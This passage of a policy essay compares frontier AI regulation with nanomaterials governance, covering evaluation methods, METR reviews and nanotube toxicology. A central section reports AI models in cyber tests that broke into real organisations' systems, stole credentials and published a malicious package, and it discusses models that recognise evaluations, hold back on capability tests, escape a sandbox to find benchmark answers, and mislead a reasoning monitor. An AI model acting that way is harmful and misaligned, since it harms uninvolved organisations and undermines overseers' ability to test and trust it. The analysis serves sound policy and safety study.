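Another approach is to apply the main duties to companies that spend heavily on frontier AI, whatever the size of a particular model. Michigan's House Bill 4668, for example, would cover any developer that had spent at least $100 million in the past year, including $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*.

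Anthropic's disclosure strengthens the case for regulating companies rather than individual models. The rules would cover a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on several models, each trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and the developer could not avoid its duties by using more efficient methods. It would also have to manage the risks of models it never released. Many useful duties, such as protecting whistleblowers and securing the most capable systems against theft, apply more naturally to a company than to a model.

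California already combines the two approaches. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* defines a "large frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Revenue is a poor measure of what a company can build, and research spending would be a better one. A start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, spend most of it on training and have nothing to sell yet.

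Spending is still a proxy, and it could miss a small team that cheaply copied the abilities of a larger company's model or found a much better training method. The one-tonne threshold in REACH leaves a comparable gap. The Reason Foundation wants states to follow common national and international standards, because developers will have to comply with many different sets of rules if five or ten more states adopt their own definitions.

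Officials would still need to know which of a company's models to examine. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These evaluators could examine a model during training and ask for more tests if the early results were unclear, which is much harder for an official who first reads about the model on release day.

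## What dangerous-capability evaluations could show by late 2026

Evaluators working inside an AI company, as Amodei proposes, would still depend on the tests available to them. By late 2026 a good test could show fairly convincingly that a model had a dangerous ability. Showing that a model lacked one was much harder, and a developer has to show this to release the model without extra safeguards.

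### How a cyber evaluation works

Developers run cyber evaluations to test whether a model can break into computer systems or help someone with little training do so. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a common type, the capture-the-flag challenge, which the company has used on Claude Mythos 5 and other models. Testers give the model a fictional scenario, for example that it is an employee attacking a company's internal network. They hide secret text, the flag, on another machine, and the model has to break in and retrieve it by any method. Scoring is easy because the model either retrieves the flag or doesn't.

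Testers also have to choose how to elicit a model's capabilities. In the runs that Anthropic describes, it switched off the monitoring and the classifiers (programs that screen for misuse) that protect its released models, because it wanted to measure what the underlying model could do. It left the model's safety training in place, although for some tests it uses "helpful-only" versions without that training. Safety training can lower the score, because a model may refuse a step that it could have carried out, and the testers would record a failure.

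The simplest score is the share of challenges the model solves. Anthropic began in February 2025 with Cybench, a set of 40 challenges, so each one was worth 2.5 percentage points. As models improved, it added harder benchmarks. The system card (the safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5 includes two that test whether a model can find new vulnerabilities in software.

No score on such a scale marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic says the results help it design safeguards, but its account does not include a score at which a particular safeguard becomes necessary. Suppose a model solves 30 of 40 challenges. To conclude that it could help a criminal attack a hospital, an evaluator has to make several assumptions that the score provides no evidence for. The hospital's network must resemble the test networks, and its security staff must not notice the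 intruder. The criminal must also be able to give the model tools as good as the testers' and get past the released model's safeguards.

### What fifty failures leave open

A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. Suppose a model attempts a hazardous task 50 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 50 failures is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. The highest success rate that is still plausible at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce 50 failures only 5 per cent of the time:

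(1 − *p*)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.058

The model could therefore succeed about once in 17 attempts, and an attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers need many more trials to bring the figure down:

| Trials, all failures | Highest plausible success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | over 99.9% |
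| 50 | 5.8% | 99.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The last column matters more for some attacks than for others. A failed break-in may alert the victim, but an attacker can ask a model to write the same piece of code a hundred times at little cost.

The calculation also applies only to the tasks, prompts and tools that the testers used. It gives no upper bound on how well the model might do on a different task, or on the same task with better supporting software.

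Results on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test unrelated to weapons or hacking, show how much the setup can affect a score. In November 2026 ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 per cent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3 per cent. A standard setup is fairer for comparing models, but an attacker has no reason to stick to it. If ARC-AGI-3 tested a dangerous ability and the developer had promised stronger safeguards at 80 per cent, the choice of setup would have decided whether the model got them.

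A score can also be too high. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that during the Hugging Face breach, an OpenAI agent broke into a third party's system because the system held information about CyberGym, the project behind the benchmark the agent was trying to solve. A model that finds the answers this way has not shown the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. In this case, though, OpenAI's models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, which shows a more alarming cyber ability than a high score would.

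### Tests with people

Much of the biological weapons danger depends on what a person can do with a model's help. A model may answer every question about a laboratory procedure correctly, yet a novice who follows its advice may still ruin the experiment. The most direct evidence comes from trials with novices, called uplift trials.

In a reply to a critic, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic has very strong biological safeguards because "we've seen concerning results in bio uplift trials". He added that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. His remark about the trials is evidence that they can detect something worrying, but without the size of the effect, outsiders cannot compare it with anyone's threshold.

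Trials with people are also hard to make large enough. Testers would need about 210 people in each group, not the 25 in the earlier example, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise in novices' success rate from 20 to 32 per cent. They can run hundreds of copies of a model at once, but they have to recruit, supervise and pay every participant, and the developer may release a better model before the trial ends.

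### When cyber tests reached real systems

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic checked 141,006 of its cyber evaluation runs. It found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, and in August it found a fourth, dating from January. In each case the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests had noticed.

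Claude Opus 4.7's task was to attack an invented company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it could not reach the simulated target, so it attacked the real company, took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

Claude Mythos 5 found instructions in its fictional network for installing a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and uploaded it to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package was online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose database Mythos 5 entered using stolen credentials.

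These incidents were an accidental test of whether capture-the-flag results apply to real systems, and to some extent they do. The models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords and exploiting pages that did not require a login, and these worked against organisations that had never agreed to take part. Anthropic at first reached only two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The incidents don't show that the models could defeat a well-defended network, but many organisations are poorly defended, and a high score is a realistic warning for them.

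The tests also exposed outsiders to a danger that did not come from any released product. Anthropic had removed the safeguards to get an accurate measurement, which is safe only if the test environment is sealed. The company later worked out that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its released models, would have blocked the first three incidents, so the model under test was more dangerous to those organisations than the same model would have been behind such classifiers.

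Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found signs of internet access. Better containment would have prevented these four incidents, but some attacks are hard to test realistically without the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions. A law that required more realistic testing would therefore also need rules on containment, monitoring and who must notify any victims.

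### What a model can do and what it will do

Capability evaluations measure whether a model can break into a system, not whether it will attack a real company when its instructions are ambiguous. Anthropic's pre-release tests for this kind of misbehaviour had given no warning of the incidents. The company had never set a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its intended limits.

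Anthropic first explained the incidents in July, calling them closer to an operational failure than to a problem with the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. It based this largely on the models' written reasoning, which repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September it published a longer assessment that withdrew much of this reassurance and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model wrote.

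The new evidence came partly from resampling. Researchers restart a model at a chosen point in the original run, sometimes after editing the information it sees, and check whether it acts differently. When they gave Mythos 5 clearer signs that it was on the real internet, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it generally carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

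Resampling also weakened the most encouraging result. The internal research model had stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, and in July Anthropic had cited this as a reason for cautious optimism. When researchers reran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued attacking in most runs, so the original stop may have been luck. A single run can show that a behaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence of how often the behaviour occurs.

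Repeated runs of one scenario can also mislead. All four runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the real company came from the same challenge, with the same coincidence of names, so counting them as four independent failures would overstate how common the problem was. Likewise, 50 refusals in one scenario are much weaker evidence of safety than refusals in 50 different scenarios.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The drop suggests real improvement, but the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. Nobody knows how often they would take such actions on a real network.

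If a model can recognise a test and behaves differently when it does, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Capability tests have a similar weakness, because a model that holds back will look less able than it is. Success on these tests is easier to interpret than failure, provided the model worked out the answer rather than finding it somewhere.

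Monitoring also has weaknesses. Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of the three original incidents. Its live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour, but a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the fact would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated and no one was being harmed.

### Capabilities that outgrow the tests

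METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's time horizon. It first records how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. If a model succeeds on half of the tasks that take a person eight hours, its horizon is eight hours, however quickly it finishes them.

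Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold in a year. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that testers could check. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

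Calibrating long tasks takes many hours of skilled work. If METR wanted three people to complete each of 50 tasks, and each task took 27 hours, it would need 4,050 hours of work, or about two years of one person's time. At the rate Kinniment and colleagues measured, the models' horizon would double in less than four months.

Some important tasks also have no answer that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results suggest that a model with a 27-hour horizon can't do every job that takes a person 27 hours. Progress is also getting harder to measure, because experts have to judge such work themselves and may disagree.

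Evaluations can still detect a real advance. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks, partly because it did well on a task that involved training a small language model quickly. METR was less certain whether the model could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely. The test was much better at ranking the two models than at showing how close the better one was to a dangerous level.

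A test becomes even less informative when it saturates, meaning that the best models score near the top. Two models that score 98 and 99 per cent may differ greatly in ability. Once a model has passed the test, its developer can no longer use it to argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. By August 2026 Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by a reader with an interest in cybersecurity. Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before.

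### What outside reviewers made of the evidence

When task scores stop being informative, a developer has to argue from weaker evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey about model use at the company to argue that its models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and people are bad at answering such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no". METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that anyone had used it to automate a key field of research.

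The August report covered misalignment in more depth and raised Anthropic's rating of that risk from "very low" to "low". It argued that the models were unlikely to have a strong ability to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop most of the catastrophic harm that lesser problems might cause.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples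 that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Their agreement with Anthropic offers limited reassurance. If a model is safe mainly because it is not very capable, that conclusion will stop holding as capability grows, and METR's own measurements show capability growing about tenfold a year on one scale. To reach the same conclusion about each new model, evaluators need either tests that the model can still fail or good evidence that it is aligned. Jurkovic and colleagues did not find good evidence of alignment in the report.

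In November METR reviewed the same report's section on automated research, this time with much more access to the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to prompt action before the danger arrives, so doubt about whether a model has crossed it is a serious weakness even if the current risk is low.

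A companion investigation tried to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, a year of work now produces what used to take between about 16 months and three years. METR had unusually good access to internal data, including results for unreleased models, so secrecy alone can't explain why the range is so wide.

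Readers outside the company have less evidence to judge by. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic was concerned that the information could help other developers move faster, which is reasonable when the danger under discussion is the speed of AI research.

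In September, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argued for publishing as much of the evidence as possible (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra 2026). Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. She thinks the companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify, and that outside investigators should spend their time producing evidence instead. If they publish it, other scientists can check their reasoning, and a company gains less by hiring a friendly evaluator. Most of the important evidence behind METR's November findings is redacted, so scientists outside Anthropic can do little of that checking.

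## How nanomaterials and frontier models differ as regulatory problems

Outsiders who cannot check AI companies' evidence have also had little say in AI policy, according to the innovation scholars Maynard and Dudley. They compared AI with nanotechnology in a 2023 commentary in *Nature Nanotechnology*, which they summarised in The Conversation. In the early 2000s, the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative brought in campaigners, educators and social scientists as well as engineers, and Congress wrote broad participation into a 2003 law. With AI, the White House had mostly consulted company chief executives, and the Senate had mostly heard from technical experts. Maynard and Dudley thought this was a mistake, because people who do not understand how a technology works can often see how it will affect them. They credit nanotechnology's broad participation with producing the partnerships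 and standards that allowed the field to thrive.

Maynard knows this history well, but he is also judging his own work, since he co-chaired the federal group on nanotechnology's health and environmental effects. He was less confident at the time. *Nanotechnology: Learning From Past Mistakes* describes a 2008 analysis in which he and his colleagues questioned whether governments, companies and scientists were applying the lessons of earlier technologies.

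The evidence that engagement worked is thin. *Nanoethics, Science Communication, and a Fourth Model for Public Engagement* calls it "unproven" whether early communication about nanotechnology produced more engaged citizens. Public debates in France drew militant protests, and by the 2010s organisers had settled for the more modest aim of learning from one another, according to *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*. Critics outside France never mobilised much of the public, as *Frames and comparators* reported in 2013, so there may have been little backlash to prevent. Consultation also did not fill the gaps in the data, as the poor response to Defra's reporting scheme showed.

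A Greenpeace campaigner quoted by the World Economic Forum (2017) regretted having worried about nanotechnology as a whole instead of working out which parts of it were dangerous, and said, "We probably lost ten years because of this." *The missing link in nanomaterials governance* (2009) similarly doubted that such a mixture of technologies was a useful unit for regulation. "AI" is at least as broad, but "frontier model" is a better category than "nanomaterial" in one respect. Silver particles and carbon nanotubes have little in common except size, whereas one frontier model may be able to help with both a cyberattack and a biological weapon. Officials therefore cannot divide those dangers among separate laws as neatly as the EU did for food pigments and face creams.

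Later comparisons have had other purposes. *Learning from Technology Governance* compares biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI to draw 15 lessons for quantum technology. The essay *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* is about hype and money. It puts US government spending on nanotechnology at a little over $45 billion since 2001, and private investment in AI at at least ten times that. AI developers can therefore pay for much better tests than nanomaterials firms could, but they also lose more money if a test delays a release.

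### What an analogy can carry over

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, compares AI with four other technologies. It considers whether each one posed security or safety risks, had both military and civilian uses, was hard for newcomers to develop, and depended on physical things that officials could control. The first four columns below show the study's answers, which for genetic engineering describe the mid-1970s. The last two columns apply the same questions to nanomaterials and frontier models.

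| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering | Nanomaterials | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Military and civilian uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Some, but rarely the main concern | Yes |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No | Often not | Yes |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Chips, but not copied files |

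On these traits, nanomaterials look most like early genetic engineering, and frontier models fall somewhere between nuclear technology and encryption. The nanomaterials record is therefore a poor guide to keeping a technology from people who would misuse it, which EPA and the European Commission never had to attempt. But Vermeer's four questions don't cover officials' ability to measure the danger, which is where nanomaterials and frontier models are most alike.

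Vermeer cites encryption as a reason for policymakers to be wary of any rule that relies heavily on controlling the spread of software or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. For about two decades the US government treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined users abroad obtained it anyway, and American software firms lost sales. Some products also kept a deliberately weak "export-grade" option that caused security problems long after the controls ended.

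Vermeer's most encouraging case is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials agreed on restrictions that allowed recombinant DNA research to resume after a voluntary pause. He attributes this success partly to the research community being small and the question being a narrow, technical one about safety. Scientists later failed to agree on a similar pause for editing human embryos, where ethics and commercial interests mattered more. A 2023 call to pause AI research also lacked consensus, and many of its signatories ignored it.

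An analogy can be useful even if the two technologies are very different. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that drew on nuclear history and found that they used it partly to warn about approaches that had failed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited oil and tobacco companies that had misrepresented important data to argue for transparency, while stating that AI companies do not necessarily have the same motives. That comparison depends on a mechanism in which a company holds evidence that officials need, and anyone can check whether the same mechanism operates in AI.

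A regulatory analogy misleads when the new case lacks the mechanism that made the original controls work. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that nuclear controls work because a few countries control plutonium and enriched uranium, which have no substitute. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, but smugglers have moved them in large numbers, and better algorithms reduce the number a developer needs.

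### Speed

Nanomaterials spread quickly by industrial standards. *NNI at 20 years* estimates that revenue from products that depended on nanotechnology grew by about 25 per cent a year from 2000 to 2020, doubling about every three years. The time horizons of AI models have been doubling in less than four months, though they measure capability rather than revenue.

How quickly a product changes matters mainly in relation to how long it takes to test. A 90-day inhalation study with three months of follow-up takes about half a year, and its results are useful for most of the time a nanotube is on the market if the manufacturer sells it unchanged for ten years. But if an AI developer releases a new model every four months, the results of a half-year trial with novices will apply to a model the company has already replaced. The OECD's process, in which laboratories in many countries take several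 years to agree on a method, would be slower still.

Many AI tests are much faster than toxicology tests, though. A developer can run thousands of cyber challenges in the time a laboratory needs to prepare an animal study. Time is therefore a serious problem for trials with people and for validating new methods, but less of one for existing automated tests.

Frequent new models also give regulators repeated chances to correct a mistake. Vermeer discusses the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to change while it is new and its effects are unknown, but expensive to change by the time they are clear. Nanotubes in a wind turbine blade will stay there for decades, but an AI developer trains a new model within months, so a requirement that comes too late for one model can still shape the next.

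### The number of producers

Neither France nor California had a complete list of the firms that made or handled nanomaterials, but officials can name most of the companies able to train a frontier model. They could therefore send each one a data call-in and know which had not replied.

These companies can also afford to answer. California's heavier duties for AI developers begin at $500 million in annual revenue. Fully testing one nanomaterial might have cost roughly $4.5 million, which is less than 1 per cent of that.

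The small number of developers also has a drawback. A few companies employ many of the people who understand the most capable models, so officials may depend on them for advice as well as data. The advantage of having few developers may not last. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that the ability to develop AI spreads quickly to smaller organisations, whose activities are hard for a government to follow. Rules written for five or ten large companies would then miss a growing share of dangerous models.

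### Copyable files

After the EU banned colloidal silver in cosmetics, the remaining supply could only shrink as people used it up. By contrast, once a model's weights have been published or stolen, anyone who has them can easily make more copies, and a ban cannot retrieve them. Officials therefore cannot rely on a later recall, which is a strong reason to decide about publication beforehand.

Many frontier models, however, run only on computers that the developer controls or rents, and customers reach them over the internet. The developer can add a safeguard or withdraw the model for every customer at once. No manufacturer could do that with nanosilver already in sports shirts or washed into a river. The developer also has records of how people use the model, and these are far better exposure data than France gets from its register. A model that stays on the developer's computers is therefore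 easier to control than a nanomaterial, but a model whose weights have escaped is much harder to control.

### Changing abilities

A model can become more capable after its release if users give it better prompts, software tools or more time to work, whereas a nanotube does not grow longer when people find better ways to handle it. A safety result for a nanotube can therefore remain valid as long as the manufacturer keeps making it the same way. A result for an AI model applies only to the setups that the testers tried, so a reassuring result needs an expiry date, which toxicity results usually do not.

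Nanomaterials are less fixed than this contrast suggests. NBCI (2022), a Japanese industry group, told European officials that carbon nanotubes differ widely in form and properties "even if the names are the same". Particles also clump, dissolve and lose their coatings. Two toxicology laboratories may not be sure that their powders match, whereas testers in London and San Francisco can be certain that they have the same model, because every exact copy of a model file contains the same numbers.

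### Systems that respond to testing

A frontier model may behave differently when it detects that it is being evaluated, a problem that does not arise with nanotubes. This undermines the usual way of validating a test, which is to check that different laboratories get the same result. If a model detects the test in every laboratory and behaves well each time, the results will agree but still be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

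Resampling partly compensates for this. AI researchers can return a model to an earlier point in a test, change something, and run it again from there, whereas a toxicologist cannot return a rat to its condition on day 40 and try a lower dose. This is an unusually direct way to investigate why a test went wrong, though researchers may still miss some of the cues that the model responded to.

### Gradual and sudden harm

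The main fear about nanotubes is lung disease after years of breathing dust. Employers can measure the dust, improve the ventilation and look for early signs of damage in workers. NIOSH tightened its recommended limit in 2013 when instruments improved. But a model that helped someone carry out a biological attack could cause enormous harm before officials had learned anything from smaller cases. For AI, monitoring after release is therefore a weaker substitute for testing before release than it was for nanomaterials.

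Sudden harm is easier to notice than gradual harm. Anthropic found its first three cyber incidents soon after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. When a dust causes disease slowly, thousands of people may inhale it before the first falls ill, and doctors may then blame smoking or another dust. AI can also cause gradual harm, but the frontier AI rules of 2023 to 2026 mainly address severe incidents.

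### What harm nanomaterials have caused

Researchers have found signs of harm in exposed workers, but they have not shown that engineered nanomaterials have caused cancer in people. In 2009 doctors published the first case series linking serious disease in workers to nanoparticles. ISHN reported it under the title *Scientific evidence still inconclusive on harmful effects of nano exposures to workers*. A case series has no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of nanoparticles from that of everything else the workers breathed.

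Later NIOSH-backed research, summarised in the National Law Review, found that workers exposed to multi-walled carbon nanotubes were significantly more likely than unexposed workers to have cellular changes associated with lung inflammation and scarring. These changes are a warning of possible disease, but many people who have them may never become ill.

The best recent evidence on breathing comes from 136 workers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland, some of whom handled nanomaterials. Researchers measured the particles near each workstation for two to four days and multiplied the result by years in the job, up to ten. They also measured how much air each worker could blow out in one second. The odds of an abnormally low result were about 1.5 to 1.7 times as high at the upper quartile of exposure as at the lower quartile when the researchers counted particles, and about 1.8 to 2.1 times as high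 when they used the surface area of particles deposited in the lungs. The stronger association with surface area fits what toxicologists had suspected since 2005.

The study is limited because the researchers estimated a decade of exposure from a few days of measurements, the workers breathed mixtures of materials, and lung function was tested only once, so the researchers could not measure any decline. Most of the associations lost statistical significance when the researchers extended the exposure estimate to 20 years. The study is good evidence for continuing to control dust, but not for identifying which nanomaterial does the damage.

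The cancer evidence comes from animals. *Some Nanomaterials and Some Fibres* (2017), from the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, classifies one long, rigid carbon nanotube product, MWCNT-7, as possibly carcinogenic to humans. IARC found the evidence in people inadequate for all carbon nanotubes and put all other types in its "not classifiable" group, which means the evidence was too weak to judge, not that they are safe.

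The EU went further. Its risk committee supported the category "may cause cancer" by inhalation, according to National Law Review's *RAC Adopts Opinion on Harmonized Classification and Labeling*, and the classification that followed covers any multi-walled tube within certain dimensions. NBCI wanted officials to classify only MWCNT-7, and in a weaker category. The dispute is about how far a result for one product applies to others of the same shape. Fibre toxicology gives the EU a good reason to generalise, but few of the tubes in the classification have had a long cancer study. Tubes thinner than 30 nanometres fall outside the classification, according to JD Supra, although they are well within the usual size range for nanomaterials.

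The animal evidence for MWCNT-7 has grown stronger since 2017. *Dose–Response Relationships for Lung Tumor and Pleural Mesothelioma Induction*, published in August 2026, links the dose of MWCNT-7 given to rats through the windpipe to lung tumours and to mesothelioma in the lining of the chest. These effects are much more serious than the inflammation seen in the 2008 mouse experiment.

In March 2024, IARC's advisers made multi-walled nanotubes a high priority for a new review (*Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs*, 2024). They cited new animal and mechanistic evidence, but no evidence on cancer in people. IARC's July 2026 newsletter lists meetings up to October 2027 on cannabis smoking, lead and cadmium, but none on nanotubes (IARC, 2026).

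### Why little observed harm proves little

No nanomaterial has caused a disaster, and no cancers have been confirmed. This could mean that the precautions were excessive, that they worked, or that disease has yet to appear. Mesothelioma usually appears decades after exposure to asbestos, and a worker who first handled nanotubes in 2006 had at most 20 years of exposure by 2026.

Suppose an official starts out thinking these three explanations equally likely and then learns that there have been no confirmed cancers. With some invented but reasonable figures, Bayes' rule gives:

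| Explanation | Chance of no confirmed cancers by 2026 | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exposures were never dangerous | 100% | 36% |
| They would have been dangerous, but precautions worked | 95% | 35% |
| They were dangerous, and cases have not yet appeared or doctors have missed them | 80% | 29% |

The official has learned very little, because each explanation predicted roughly the same thing.

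Small studies add to the difficulty. In *Association of pulmonary, cardiovascular, and hematologic metrics*, Schubauer-Berigan, Dahm and colleagues examined 108 workers at 12 American facilities that handled carbon nanotubes or nanofibres. If exposure gave each worker an extra 1-in-200 lifetime risk of cancer, which is high for a workplace hazard, there would still be a 58 per cent chance of no extra cases in the group, even if scientists followed every worker until death.

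Comparing similar workers with and without precautions would settle the matter. *Exposure of Rats to Multi-Walled Carbon Nanotubes* notes that before commercial production began, scientists were already worried about people who handled multi-walled nanotubes. There was therefore no long period in which everyone worked unprotected, which makes the comparison hard. Some laboratory researchers used no protective equipment, but they would be a useful comparison group only if someone had recorded their exposure and followed their health. NIOSH has begun to do this with its Carbon Nanotube Registry, which will follow American workers to look for chronic disease, according to eLCOSH's *The Nanotechnology Research Center Carbon Nanotube Registry* (2024).

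Whether precaution was justified will probably depend on the material. Rats exposed to long, rigid nanotubes developed tumours, so giving respirators to people who handle them looks like a sound decision, whether or not any worker would have become ill without one. There is no similar evidence for nanoscale gold in face cream, so the EU's ban on it may or may not have prevented harm.

A year without an AI-assisted biological attack is just as ambiguous, since the models may be too weak, the safeguards may be working, or nobody may have tried hard enough. AI developers can narrow down the explanation in ways that nanomaterials regulators could not, by testing a model with its safeguards removed and counting the suspicious requests that the safeguards block. However, a blocked request does not show that the person would have succeeded.

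## What the record implies for AI reporting, testing and release rules

A year without an attack proves little, so officials need other evidence to decide how strict AI rules should be, and researchers disagree about how much evidence is enough. No government has applied the regulatory instruments used for nanomaterials to frontier models for long enough to measure the results, so any lesson drawn from nanomaterials for AI is an inference.

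### The dispute over evidence

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties. He wrote that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". The same year, seventeen academics argued that the risks should meet a high standard of evidence before policymakers adopt "highly committal" policies. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until researchers understood the marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of existing computer systems.

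*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes all three and argues that this standard can prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies choose what to disclose. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, and the company fixed the problem without publishing a report on what went wrong. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure. A good safety record can mislead too, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it exploded.

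Casper and colleagues base their main argument on a distinction between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with a system, while process rules govern how they do it, for example by making them register a model or report an incident. They accept that scientific ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 process rules, including outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

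The two sides are closer than the argument suggests, and their remaining dispute is mostly about restrictions on release. Rishi Bommasani, first author of the seventeen academics' article, was also a lead writer of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. That report recommends rules that generate evidence and rejects the idea that only observed harm counts. It notes that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, are wary of burdensome rules but think the chief task of regulation, at least for now, may be to reduce uncertainty about the risks.

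The nanomaterials record supports Casper and colleagues' case for reporting rules. Defra refused to make reporting compulsory because it lacked evidence of harm, and its voluntary scheme then received 13 responses. But the poor data in France's register suggest that Casper and colleagues expect too much of process rules, because a reporting duty produces evidence only if someone checks the reports and can demand what is missing.

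Asking for more evidence also affects some groups more than others. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on US federal AI policy, found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law than other commenters. Officials who rely only on what commenters submit will get an uneven selection of evidence.

### Reporting

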